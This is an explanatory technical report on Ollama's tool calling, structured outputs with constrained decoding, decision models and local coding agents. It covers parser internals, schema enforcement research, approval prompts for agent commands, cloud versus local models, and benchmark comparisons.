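# Ollama's tool calling, structured outputs and local agents

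## Ollama and how its tool calling works

Ollama is a free program that downloads large language models and runs them on the user's own computer. Ollama Inc. publishes the code under the permissive MIT licence. Jeffrey Morgan, its chief executive, started it with a friend from college. The two had earlier built Kitematic, a tool that made the Docker container software easier to run. Docker bought Kitematic in 2015, and their work there became Docker Desktop. Ollama came out in 2023. When it announced its July 2026 funding round, Ollama (2026) reported 8.9 million developers as users and $88 million raised in total. Dotson (2026), in *Open-source AI developer tool Ollama raises $65M to grow its platform*, gives the same 8.9 million as a monthly figure. The number comes from the company, which does not explain how it counts a developer, so it is only a rough guide to size.

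The models that Ollama runs locally are open-weight. Their makers, including Meta, Alibaba, Google and Mistral, publish the parameters (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) for anyone to download and run. With a closed model, the user sends text to the maker's servers and never receives the parameters. Both kinds of language model read tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, and write them one at a time. Tokens are their only output, so a model cannot look up a web page or open a file on its own.

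Once installed, Ollama runs as a server that answers requests from other programs on the same machine. Its address is `localhost:11434`, where "localhost" means this computer and 11434 is the port, a number the operating system uses to direct traffic to the right program. A chat window, script or code editor sends a request there in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The request names a model and includes the conversation so far. Local requests need no password, which is convenient at home but a security problem if someone opens the port to the internet. Since September 2025, the server can also pass requests on to cloud models, which run on remote machines.

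### One tool call, step by step

Ollama added tool calling on 25 July 2024, announcing support for Llama 3.1 and other popular models in *Tool support* (2024). The post's example is a question about the weather in Toronto, and Ollama has used versions of it ever since. It is a good example because today's weather cannot be in the model's parameters, which were fixed in training months or years ago. Another program with access to a weather service can get the answer, and tool calling lets the model generate a request for it.

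The calling program first sends the user's question and a list of tools. Each tool has a function name (here `get_current_weather`), a plain-English sentence describing what the function does, and a JSON schema, which is a machine-readable description of its arguments. In the 2024 example, the only argument was a city. Ollama's *Streaming responses with tool calling* (2025) gives a fuller version that requires a location and a temperature format, either "celsius" or "fahrenheit". Ollama receives only this description of the tool, and the code that contacts the weather service stays with the caller. Since November 2024, Ollama's Python library has also accepted ordinary functions as tools and generated the schema from them, so Python programmers don't have to write it by hand.

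Ollama then has to turn all this into one stretch of text, because the model takes text as input. Each model is trained on a particular pattern of markers that show where the user's message begins and ends and where the reply should start. The chat template reproduces that pattern. The *Template* page of Ollama's documentation gives the template for two Mistral models as an example. It puts the tool list, as JSON, between a pair of markers directly before the user's message, but only if that message is the last or next to last in the conversation. Taken literally, this means that the prompt no longer includes the tools once a tool call and its result have followed the user's message.

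Now the model writes. If its training covered tool use, it may produce a call in place of an answer. A test case in Ollama's code contains the raw output of a Mistral model at this point: a marker that announces tool calls, followed by a JSON list with one call for San Francisco and this one for Toronto:

```json
{"name": "get_current_weather", "arguments": {"format": "celsius", "location": "Toronto, Canada"}}
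```

The model outputs a tool call as text. Ollama's parser, the code that reads this output, finds the tool call, removes it from the visible reply and puts the function name and arguments in a separate field called `tool_calls`. The caller gets a reply that contains this field and, usually, no prose.

The server's part ends here, because it has only the description of `get_current_weather` and cannot run the function. The request format in Ollama's *Generate a chat message* defines the field as "Tool calls requested by the assistant". The model proposes a call, and the calling program runs it, refuses it or asks the user first. The calling program therefore has to make any permission check, which matters far more for a function that deletes files than for a weather lookup.

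Ollama has since added some tools of its own. By May 2026 its server code included handlers for web search and fetching web pages, according to the code's public reference, pkg.go.dev's *server* (2026). The June 2026 release of Ollama (2026) also had a separate package that runs an agent loop, with built-in tools and a step for approving them. Even there, the model only produces text, and ordinary program code executes the tool.

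If the caller runs the function, it adds the model's call to the conversation, followed by the result in a new message with the role "tool" (the other roles are "system", "user" and "assistant"). It then sends the whole conversation back to Ollama, because each request must include the full history. The template puts the result between its own markers, and the model can then use it to answer the question.

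Ollama's current guide, *Tool calling*, has complete code for this cycle, with New York in place of Toronto. Its "weather service" looks up temperatures in a fixed table of three cities, so it always returns 22°C for New York and "Unknown" for Toronto. The model cannot distinguish the table's output from a real thermometer reading because it receives both as short text.

A model can also generate several tool calls at once. In the guide's example, a question about temperature and conditions in New York and London leads to four calls, and the caller sends back a result for each. Each result includes the function's name but not the city, so only the order shows which temperature belongs to London. A caller that runs the functions in parallel and returns results as they finish could easily swap the two cities' temperatures.

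### Finding the call in the text

Parsing is the least robust step in this cycle, because the model can write anything, including a mix of prose and a call. For the first ten months, whenever a request included tools, Ollama's server waited for the model to finish, then tried to read the whole output as JSON to determine whether it was a call or an answer. This handled malformed output well, but users saw nothing until the last token was done. Chat programs normally stream text, showing it as the model produces it. With tools, however, a call could begin at any point, so streaming could have shown the user part of one.

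In May 2025 Ollama replaced this with a parser that works on the output as it arrives. The parser uses the model's template to find the prefix that the model writes before a tool call. The template already contains this prefix because Ollama needs it to reproduce earlier calls in the conversation. The parser can therefore let ordinary text through while checking for the prefix.

According to its source code, Ollama's 2025 parser collects tokens in a buffer. If the end of the buffer matches the beginning of the prefix, the parser releases everything before the match and holds the rest until more text shows whether it is the prefix. Once the full prefix arrives, the parser counts opening and closing brackets until they balance, which marks the end of the JSON. It then looks for a name that is a string and arguments that form a JSON object. The template also supplies the labels for these two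 fields, since they can differ between models.

The Toronto example from May 2025 shows the effect. Alibaba's Qwen3 first streams its reasoning, with about 0.03 seconds between the last two pieces of text. Then nothing arrives for about 0.4 seconds, presumably while the parser holds back the tokens of the tool call, until the complete call arrives in one piece.

Some models leave out the prefix even though their training included it. Ollama found that in practice they do this only at the start of an output, so if the output opens with bare JSON, the parser tries to read it as a tool call. If the JSON doesn't have the right form, the user gets it as ordinary text. Once an output has opened with prose, the parser accepts bare JSON as a call only if the model's template has no prefix; otherwise it requires the prefix.

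The prefix rule was also meant to stop the parser from counting the same call twice. In Ollama's example, a user asks for conditions in Sydney and the model writes a proper call with the prefix. The model then says it has no real-time data, proposes to assume what the function will return, and writes the same JSON again without the prefix. The old parser just looked for JSON, so it counted two calls instead of one. A duplicate weather call only wastes a lookup, but a duplicate call to an email tool sends the message twice. Under the new rule, the second copy should no longer count, because it has no prefix and does not open the output. Ollama says only that reliability "should be improved", and it published no measurements with that claim.

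Parsing has changed again since then. Pkg.go.dev's *tools* (2025) shows that by September 2025 the parser took the caller's list of tools as an input along with the template, so it could in principle check a name against that list. For many newer models, Ollama now writes a dedicated renderer, which builds the prompt in program code, and often a dedicated parser. Ollama's *Commit graph* records both for Google's Gemma 4, including a rewrite of the renderer to match the official template exactly. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's announcements, shows the same for Ripple, a coding model added in November 2026.

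Until the release of 21 November 2026 fixed the problem, Ollama dropped any part of a tool's JSON schema that it had no field for. A caller could restrict an argument in the tool description, and the restriction might never reach the model.

### Where the "tools" label comes from

Ollama's website has a category for models that support tools, and the command `ollama show` prints a list of a model's capabilities, which may include "tools". This label mostly reflects the model's template, rather than the result of a test. According to the documentation, tool support comes from adding a place for the tool list to the template. A model imported without a template gets a default that passes the user's input straight through, with no place for tools. Before using a model, the server can check whether it has the capabilities a request needs and return an error that names any that are missing.

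So the same parameters can have the label in one copy and lack it in another. A user described a case in *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a post on the forum of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. The user had noticed many models behaving oddly in Ollama and examined a copy of Gemma 4 as a test case. The model's Hugging Face page showed a long and complex template. The model itself was fine, but the template that reached Ollama had room only for a system message, a user message and a reply, and not for tools.

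Ollama's code from May 2026 has a setting for this mismatch, which applies when the template inside the model file offers more capabilities than Ollama's own template. Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026), published on 5 June, announced version 0.30. This version uses llama.cpp, a separate open-source project, to run models in GGUF, a common file format for open-weight models. Ollama promises that a model's tool calling "carries over" and recommends `ollama show` for checking this.

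The label doesn't show how well a model uses tools, or whether it uses them at all. llama.cpp's *function-calling.md* lists DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, among those whose tool-call format the software supports, but adds a note that the model "seems reluctant to call any tools?"

### What still goes wrong

A model can make a valid tool call that gives the wrong answer, and Ollama's announcement of the new parser contains an example. The Python code there gives Qwen3 a single tool, which adds two numbers, and asks what three minus one is. The model calls the addition function with the arguments 3 and 1, which returns 4. It could have passed −1 as the second number, or ignored the tool and answered "2". Ollama worked as designed, since the parser found the call, the name was valid and the arguments were numbers. Nobody at the company seems to have noticed the mistake, and a person skimming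 an agent's log would probably miss it too.

The model can also make up arguments. The user in the Toronto example never mentions a temperature scale, but the tool requires one, so the model filled in "celsius", which is a sensible guess for a Canadian city. If a tool requires an account number or file path that the user hasn't given, the model will make one up in the same way. The parser of May 2025 had no check that would catch this. It did not compare arguments with the schema or the function name with the list of tools.

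That leaves the checking to the caller, and the official examples differ on how to do it. One returns the message "Unknown tool" when the model calls a function that doesn't exist, so the model can correct itself. Another, a loop for longer tasks, skips the call without replying and runs the model again. This loop has no limit on rounds, so it could run indefinitely if the model keeps calling the same missing function.

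Calls can also go missing, either because the model answers from memory when it should have used the tool or because Ollama loses the call. If the prefix was there but the JSON after it was malformed, the 2025 parser discarded the text, and the caller received neither a call nor an error. A later bug silently dropped tool calls from GLM, a family of Chinese models, at the end of generation until version 0.32.3 fixed it, according to the update notes in FreeBSD's *misc/ollama* record. Callers can't easily tell whether the model made no call or Ollama lost it, so some of the failures that users blame on a model may be Ollama's.

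Prompt length also affects tool calling. Tool descriptions and results take up room in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Ollama advises a window of 32,000 tokens or more for better tool calling, though it calls the evidence for this anecdotal. A larger window uses more memory.

One remedy for missed calls is to force the model to call a tool, which the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs allow through a setting called `tool_choice`. Ollama's documentation of May 2026 shows no such field in its own request format, where tools are functions the model "may call". Ollama also accepts requests in Anthropic's format, but lists `tool_choice` as unsupported there. The setting was already missing from its OpenAI-style interface in 2024, according to Ollama's *Compare commits*. A caller can prevent tool calls by leaving out the list of tools. To require a call, the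 closest substitute is to ask for a reply in a fixed JSON format with a function name and arguments, and treat that reply as the call. Ollama can enforce such a format by blocking every token that would break it. Its tool-call parser can't do this because it reads the text only after the model has written it.

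## How structured outputs hold a reply to a JSON schema

A program can prompt a model to reply in JSON with Canada's name, capital and languages, but nothing enforces the request. The model may open with a friendly sentence, leave out a comma or rename a field, and then the program can't read the reply.

Ollama's older JSON mode, set with `"format": "json"` as shown in Ollama's *structured outputs*, requests valid JSON but lets the model choose the fields. A reply about Canada could give its population and area but omit its capital. Since 6 December 2024, `format` has also accepted a full JSON schema. The example in Ollama's *Structured outputs* (2024) requires two strings, `name` and `capital`, and a list of strings, `languages`. Llama 3.1 replies with Canada, Ottawa, and a list containing English and French.

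*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compares similar options on 100 tasks, each with an instruction, a schema and the correct output. For every model tested, enforcing the schema worked significantly better than enforcing only JSON syntax, which worked better than enforcing nothing.

### From schema to permitted tokens

Before a model writes a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software called the sampler converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token. Constrained decoding changes the scores before the draw, so the sampler can only pick a token that fits the required format.

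To determine which tokens fit, the software first translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules describing every valid reply. Ollama uses grammar code from llama.cpp for this. The rule format in llama.cpp's *GBNF Guide* can also express constraints unrelated to JSON, such as limiting a model's reply to emoji. For the Canada schema, the rules require an opening brace, then a key, a colon, a value of the right type, and so on. The value after `"capital":` must start with a quotation mark. The grammar allows almost any text inside the quotation marks, so it can't ensure that the model answers Ottawa.

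The sampler then sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, and rescales the rest to add up to one:

p′(t) = p(t)m(t) / Σ p(u)m(u)

Here p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and m(t) is 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary.

In an invented example, a field allows only "celsius" or "fahrenheit", and each unit name is a single token. The model gives kelvin a probability of 0.5, fahrenheit 0.3 and celsius 0.2. The mask removes kelvin. The two remaining probabilities add up to 0.5, so fahrenheit gets 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and celsius gets 0.4. The reply is certain to be valid, but if the source text reported a laboratory reading in kelvin, it is also certain to be false, and the caller can't see that the model gave the highest probability to a unit the schema excludes.

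Checking the whole vocabulary against the grammar at every step is slow, so the sampler in Ollama's 2025 code first draws a token without the grammar and checks only that one. If the grammar doesn't allow the token, the sampler applies the grammar to the full vocabulary and draws again. The probabilities are the same as if it had checked the whole vocabulary first, although settings that discard unlikely tokens before the draw can shift them a little. In the example, the first draw gives fahrenheit with probability 0.3 and kelvin, which isn't allowed, with probability 0.5. The redraw after kelvin gives fahrenheit with probability 0.6, so the total probability of fahrenheit is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Ollama recommends a temperature of 0 for structured outputs, which makes the sampler always take the most probable allowed token, so this field would read "fahrenheit" every time.

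That sampler belongs to Ollama's own engine, which gained grammar support in Ollama 0.6.7 and calls the same llama.cpp grammar code. The method used on Apple computers is less clear. In March 2026, Ollama (2026) previewed a version for them built on MLX, Apple's machine learning framework. The November release notes that Releasebot republished mention ready-made files for MLX and for XGrammar, another constrained decoding library, so the Apple version probably uses XGrammar.

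Unlike the tool-call parser, a schema can prevent malformed JSON, but it also stops the model from answering in prose. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, used to get structured replies from Ollama through tool calling. LangChain made the schema feature the default in version 0.3.0 of its Ollama package.

### Valid replies that are wrong or incomplete

The schema guarantees only the form of a reply, so a valid reply can still contain wrong values. In *llm-ollama 0.9.0* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison gave a local vision model a photo of two pelicans and a schema with a species, a description and a count. The reply was valid but counted one pelican. *Using Structured Outputs*, a guide to rollama, an R package for Ollama, contains a similar error that it doesn't mention. A model with 1 billion parameters is told to extract populations from three short texts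 and write the numbers out in full. It gets Germany and Japan right but gives Brazil a population of 215, dropping the word "million".

A schema can also force an answer where no good one exists. Boundary's *structured outputs create false confidence* gives the example of a receipt-reading program that is given a picture of an elephant. A free-text reply could point out the problem, but a strict receipt schema allows only receipt fields. Boundary prefers to parse free-form replies. A simpler fix is to add an option for cases with no good answer. Ollama's image example does this for the setting, which can be "Indoor", "Outdoor" or "Unknown", but not for the time of day, which must be morning, afternoon, evening or night. For a palm tree under a blue sky, the model returned "Afternoon", which may be a guess.

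The grammar gives the model no information about what the fields are for, a point Liquid AI's *structured output* makes about llama.cpp. Ollama therefore recommends putting the schema in the prompt as well.

A reply can also end in the middle of the JSON if it reaches the length limit, even though every token up to then was allowed. One of Ollama's 2024 examples has separate code to catch this error.

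Then there are schemas that the software can't fully enforce. JSON Schema has many features, such as patterns for strings and conditions linking one field to another, and grammar engines support only some of them. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected about 10,000 real schemas and tested six constrained decoding systems, including llama.cpp. Using a small Llama model, they measured how often the output was valid:

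| Schemas | No constraint | llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 95% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 57% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 39% |

The failures include schemas that llama.cpp rejected and those that took longer than 40 seconds. Accepting a schema but enforcing only part of it is worse than rejecting it, because the caller can at least see a rejection. In a separate test suite covering 45 feature categories, llama.cpp let invalid data through in 7. These results are nearly two years old and llama.cpp has changed since, but it still makes sense to check each reply against the schema, as Ollama's Python examples do.

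As of December 2026, Ollama's cloud doesn't support structured outputs. A program that relies on them with a local model loses the guarantee that replies will follow its JSON schema if its user switches to a cloud model.

### Do constraints make models reason worse?

The worry that strict formats weaken reasoning goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on the same tasks with free-form answers, with a format requested in the prompt, and with JSON mode. Reasoning generally got worse as the format got stricter, while classification often stayed as good or improved. One cause was the order of the JSON fields. On Last Letter, a task that asks for the last letters of several names joined together, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model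 had to give its answer before writing any reasoning.

Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, the company behind the constrained decoding library Outlines. The prompts in the original study differed between conditions, and one of the JSON-mode prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts and found small gains from constraints. The company has an interest in that result, and the test was small. Last Letter has 150 questions, so a four-point gain is six more correct answers. Geng and colleagues also found equal or slightly better accuracy with llama.cpp's constraints.

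The table shows accuracy in percent, first without and then with an enforced structure. The figures from Tam and colleagues come from their later test on GPT-4o mini, in which they enforced a full schema instead of JSON mode. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and Shuffled Objects is a set of problems about who holds what after a series of swaps.

| Test | GSM8K | Last Letter | Shuffled Objects |
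|---|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | 94.6 → 91.7 | 83.1 → 86.1 | 82.9 → 81.8 |
| Kurt, Llama 3 8B | 77 → 78 | 73 → 77 | 41 → 44 |
| Geng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1 → 82.4 | 50.7 → 52.0 | 52.6 → 52.6 |

These differences are small and go both ways. In *The Format Tax* (2026), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick separated two possible causes by testing the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. In six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three recent closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, but the tests may just have been easy for them. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

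Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that, for a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning, masking can't lower the chance of the correct answer as long as the constraint allows it. The proof follows from the formula above. At each step, masking divides the probability of an allowed token by the total probability of all allowed tokens, which is at most 1. In the temperature example, the chance of the correct answer rises from 0.3 to 0.6 if that answer is fahrenheit, but falls from 0.5 to zero if it is kelvin. In experiments on eleven open models, constraints that encoded something about the answer, such as "exactly four letters", improved results by up to 17.4%. Some of the benefit comes from the scoring, which counts a correct answer in an unreadable format as wrong.

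The most worrying results come from very small models, which are attractive for running locally. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with under 2 billion parameters. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of answers that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers given without enforcement were in JSON that a program couldn't use.

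The drop in accuracy in Ray's calendar test is harder to explain away. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn requests into calendar entries. With JSON requested in the prompt, all 200 replies were valid and 91.5% were correct. With the schema enforced, all were still valid but only 48.0% were correct. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, which a calendar would accept.

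This result is odd in light of the proof. If all the replies were valid anyway, a mask that removed only invalid tokens should have changed very little. Something else probably differed between the two conditions. Perhaps the prompt was different, or the software imposed a field order or spacing that the schema didn't require. The result is a reason to test a small model with the exact software and schema it will run with, but it doesn't show that masking itself makes models worse at arithmetic or scheduling.

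A common remedy is to let the model reason in free text and apply the schema only to the final answer. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer freely and reformat the answer in a second step. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) had proposed in January to do both in one pass, switching to constrained output when the model writes certain trigger tokens. With Ollama, a caller can send one request without a schema and a second to put the answer into JSON, though this takes another model call.

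An alternative that takes less compute is to put a reasoning field before the answer field in the schema, but the order of the fields in the reply needs checking. In Ollama's first Canada example, the schema lists `name`, `capital` and `languages`, while the reply has them in alphabetical order. Alphabetical order would put "answer" before "reasoning", the same order that hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance.

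### Decision models

When a schema offers a fixed set of options, the reply contains one of them and doesn't show how likely the others were. Adding a "confidence" field doesn't really help, because the model generates the number as text, like the rest of the reply. In Ollama's 2024 image example, the model filled in 0.9 and 1.0 for this field.

On 29 September 2026 Ollama (2026) announced support for decision models, which return a probability for every option. They follow the design of Jev, an interface from the company TypeSafe. The caller sends a text and a set of questions to `/v1/systemone`. Each question asks for a choice between options, a yes or no, or a score on a scale.

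Ollama's example is a message from a customer who was charged twice and wants a refund. The model assigns it to the billing team with a probability of 0.985, against 0.012 for technical support and 0.003 for "other". It gives a probability of 0.997 that the customer explicitly asked for a refund. Urgency is less clear, with probabilities of 0.378 for "Routine", 0.429 for "Soon" and 0.193 for "Urgent". Counting these levels as 0, 1 and 2 gives a weighted average of 0.429 + 2 × 0.193 = 0.815, which is the score in the reply.

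The reply also has confidence values, 0.922 for the team and only 0.046 for the urgency. Ollama's announcement doesn't define them, but both match a standard formula, one minus the ratio of the probabilities' entropy (a measure of how evenly they are spread) to the highest entropy possible for that number of options. A program could use these values to send unclear cases to a person.

In the temperature example, a decision model with the same preferences would return 0.6 for fahrenheit and 0.4 for celsius, so the caller would see that the choice was close. The probabilities still wouldn't show any preference for kelvin, because they cover only the listed options. An option like "other" is therefore as useful here as in a schema.

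Ollama launched the feature with three models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. The largest, Nimble, averaged 91 milliseconds per decision on a fast Apple laptop. In November Ollama added AutoTrust, a family of three models, two of which can also read images. The announcement reports accuracy on 3,880 decisions from 13 public data sets but has no figures on calibration, meaning whether answers with a probability of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. Anyone who wants to act automatically on answers above some probability threshold would have to measure calibration on their own data.

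## Running agents and coding assistants on Ollama

An agent is a model that goes through the tool-calling cycle again and again until its task is done. The agent program is the software that runs this loop and executes the tools. Say a Python function in a file called `stats.py` computes an average but crashes on an empty list, and a user asks a coding agent to make it return 0 instead. The agent program offers three tools, for reading files, editing files and running commands. The work might go like this:

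1. The model calls the reading tool on `stats.py`. The result contains the line `return sum(xs) / len(xs)`.
2. The model calls the editing tool to change the line to `return sum(xs) / len(xs) if x else 0`.
3. The model calls the command tool to run the project's tests. They fail with `NameError: name 'x' is not defined`.
4. The model calls the editing tool again and replaces `x` with `xs`.
5. The model calls the command tool to rerun the tests, which pass. It then writes a short reply without a tool call, and the loop ends.

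The edit in step 2 broke the function, and the error message gave the model the information it needed to repair the function. Ollama's server only answered six requests, and the agent program did everything else.

### Old agent programs, new address

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends requests in Anthropic's format, while OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses OpenAI's. The formats differ in details such as field names, so a server must support both to work with both programs. Ollama has accepted OpenAI's format since February 2024. Version 0.14 added support for Anthropic's, which Ollama's *Claude Code with Anthropic API compatibility* (2026) announced on 16 January.

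Claude Code can use Ollama without changes to its code. The user sets its server address to `http://localhost:11434` and gives it a placeholder key, which the local server ignores. Some programs require a particular Anthropic model name, so Ollama's current documentation suggests copying a local model under a name such as `claude-3-5-sonnet`. Requests for that name then go to the copied model. Ollama is only partly compatible with Anthropic's API. For example, its token counts are approximate, so a program that uses them to decide when to shorten a conversation may do so too early or too late.

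On 15 January, Ollama (2026) published instructions for Codex, which can read, change and run code in the user's working directory. On 23 January, Ollama (2026) added `ollama launch`, a command that lets the user pick a model and then configures and starts one of four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode or Droid).

Ollama's *OpenClaw* (2026) extended the command on 1 February to OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people use through WhatsApp, Telegram and other messaging services. Its first code dates from November 2025, and by mid-February it had 196,000 stars on GitHub, according to Willison (2026). Ollama's *The simplest and fastest way to setup OpenClaw* (2026) reduced installation and setup to one command. The post advises running OpenClaw in an isolated environment, which is sensible because it can clear an inbox and send emails. Sent emails can't be undone, whereas a coding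 agent's mistakes often show up in tests and can be reversed with version control.

### Permission to run commands

A command tool can do anything the user could do in a terminal, including deleting or uploading files. Claude Code therefore asks for approval of almost every command by default. Willison calls this tedious and says it makes agents much less effective at solving problems by brute force. The alternative is "YOLO mode", in which the agent program runs every command without asking.

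As a compromise, the program can use lists of allowed and blocked commands. It runs the allowed commands without asking, refuses the blocked ones and asks the user about the rest. These lists are easy to get wrong. For example, running a project's tests looks harmless, but it executes whatever code the tests contain, which the model may have just written.

Ollama built a similar agent loop of its own in January 2026, which Phoronix's *ollama 0.14 Can Make Use Of Bash For Letting AI/LLMs Run Commands* reported from a test release. The user had to turn it on with `ollama run --experimental`, and the model could then run terminal commands and search the web. The loop had approval prompts and command lists, and pkg.go.dev's *cmd* (2026) also documents a `yoloMode` setting that skipped all approvals.

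It isn't clear what happened to this loop. The same reference shows its code in version 0.24.0, from May 2026, with a warning that the latest version no longer contains it. The listing appears to cover a copy of Ollama's code, so it is weak evidence about the original. Ollama's June release still included an agent loop, so the company probably moved or rewrote the code rather than dropping it.

### What "local" covers

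People use "local agent" for three arrangements that differ in what leaves the machine.

If the model and all tools run on the user's computer, the agent works offline, and data stays there unless a command sends it elsewhere. Adding online search sends queries off the computer, and these can contain part of an error message or a customer's name. With a cloud model and local tools, the agent still edits files on the user's disk, but it sends the text of every file it reads to a remote server as part of the conversation.

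The commands for running local and cloud models look almost the same. `glm-4.7-flash` runs on the user's machine, while `glm-4.7:cloud` runs on Ollama's cloud service. Ollama's February tutorial says that OpenClaw "all runs on your own hardware", but the command it gives selects a cloud model, `kimi-k2.5:cloud`. Ollama's *Subagents and web search in Claude Code* (2026) also starts with a cloud model. Subagents let the model hand side tasks to copies of itself, each with its own conversation, while Ollama handles the web searches. According to Plushcap's *August 2026 Summaries* (2026), Ollama says it retains no data from its cloud service, but using the service still sends text off the user's machine.

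In October 2026 Ollama's *Cloud models* listed 17 models, all with the "tools" label. Prices are in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1M | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1M | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1M | 1.40 | 4.40 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 1M | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1M | 1.40 | 4.40 |
| Kimi K3 | 1M | 3.00 | 15.00 |
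| Kimi K2.7 Code | 256K | 0.95 | 4.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 256K | 0.95 | 4.00 |
| MiniMax M3 | 500K | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 192K | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1M | 0.68 | 2.09 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 256K | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 256K | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 256K | 0.015 | 0.60 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 256K | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 | 256K | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss | 128K | from 0.07 | from 0.30 |

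Only Gemma 4, gpt-oss, Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron 3 Nano also have download sizes in this list. The other 13 appear only as cloud models because of their size, although their makers publish the parameters of many of them. Mistral Large 4, for example, has 1.05 trillion parameters, which would take about 525 GB even at four bits each.

### Memory and context

A local model's parameters have to fit in memory, preferably the graphics processor's. Quantization reduces the memory they need by storing them at lower precision. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters takes about 71 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter. The version that NVIDIA recommends for coding agents stores most parameters at about four bits and takes 23 GB.

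Lower precision reduces a model's quality, but it is hard to say by how much. In November 2024, Willison reported in *41 posts tagged “ollama”* an often-repeated result from Paul Gauthier, who makes the coding tool Aider. A Qwen 2.5 model scored 71.4% on Aider's test at full precision and 53.4% in Ollama's four-bit version. Willison doesn't give the context window for either run, and a window that is too short can also lower a score. The result also covers only one model, which is now two years old.

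The context window needs memory too, because the software stores intermediate results for every token in it. In January 2026 Ollama raised its recommended minimum for coding agents from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. With a window of that size, GLM-4.7 Flash needs about 23 GB of graphics memory, which nearly fills a 24 GB card. *Local model inference with Ollama* (Swanson, 2026) gives 16 GB as the minimum for the smaller gpt-oss model, which has 20 billion parameters.

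Speed depends more on how many parameters a model uses for each token than on how many it has. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token. All 30 billion still have to be in memory, but each token takes far less computation than if the model used them all.

### How well local agents work

Two days after `ollama launch` came out, Mori (2026) tested Claude Code with four local models on a MacBook with 32 GB of memory and concluded that the setup wasn't practical (*I Tried Running Claude Code Locally with Ollama v0.15*). Mori works for Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Anthropic's services.

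When asked to write FizzBuzz, a standard beginner's program, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, replied that the tenth FizzBuzz is 15. Gemma 3 didn't support tools, so Ollama returned an error. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, took 34 seconds to write a web page counter with unclosed tags. Qwen2.5 Coder, with 14 billion, took 57 seconds to produce a call to Claude Code's task-list tool, which doesn't write code, and the call appeared on the screen as text instead of running.

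Mori's main explanation is that Claude Code's tool descriptions alone take about 11,000 tokens, too many for small models to handle. That is plausible, but Mori used none of the three local models that Ollama recommended for coding agents. Mori also doesn't mention raising the context window, and if it was smaller than the tool descriptions, the models never received all of them. The trial shows what happens when someone connects Claude Code to whatever small model is already on their laptop, which many people probably did.

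Models that need a similar amount of memory have improved a lot since. The table shows scores from the Alibaba Qwen team's August 2026 model card for Qwen3.8 27B. Muse Glimmer is Meta's open-weight model for local agents, and Qwen3.7 Plus and Claude Opus 4.6 are hosted models. Terminal-Bench tests models on command-line tasks, SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE on software engineering, and OSWorld on tasks on a computer desktop.

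| Test | Qwen3.6 27B | Qwen3.8 27B | Muse Glimmer 30B | Qwen3.7 Plus | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.4 | 73.0 | 51.7 | 64.0 | 78.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.5 | 61.7 | 51.2 | 57.6 | 53.4 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 13.3 | 42.2 | – | 14.2 | – |
| OSWorld-Verified | 63.9 | 84.3 | 65.9 | 73.3 | 72.7 |

By Qwen's own numbers, Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on a good laptop when quantized, is close to or ahead of a leading hosted model from six months earlier. But the SWE-bench Pro comparison is unfair to Claude Opus, because Qwen corrected faulty tasks and reran the other models but used Anthropic's published score for Opus. Qwen also ran most of the coding tests with a context window of 256,000 tokens, four times what Ollama recommends, and presumably at full precision. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of harder tasks, the model completed only 20.4% on the first attempt.

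The agent program also affects a model's score. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* gives Terminal-Bench scores for GPT-5 that range from 33.9% to 49.6% depending on the agent program. That gap is larger than the one between Qwen3.8 27B and Opus 4.6 on the newer version of Terminal-Bench.

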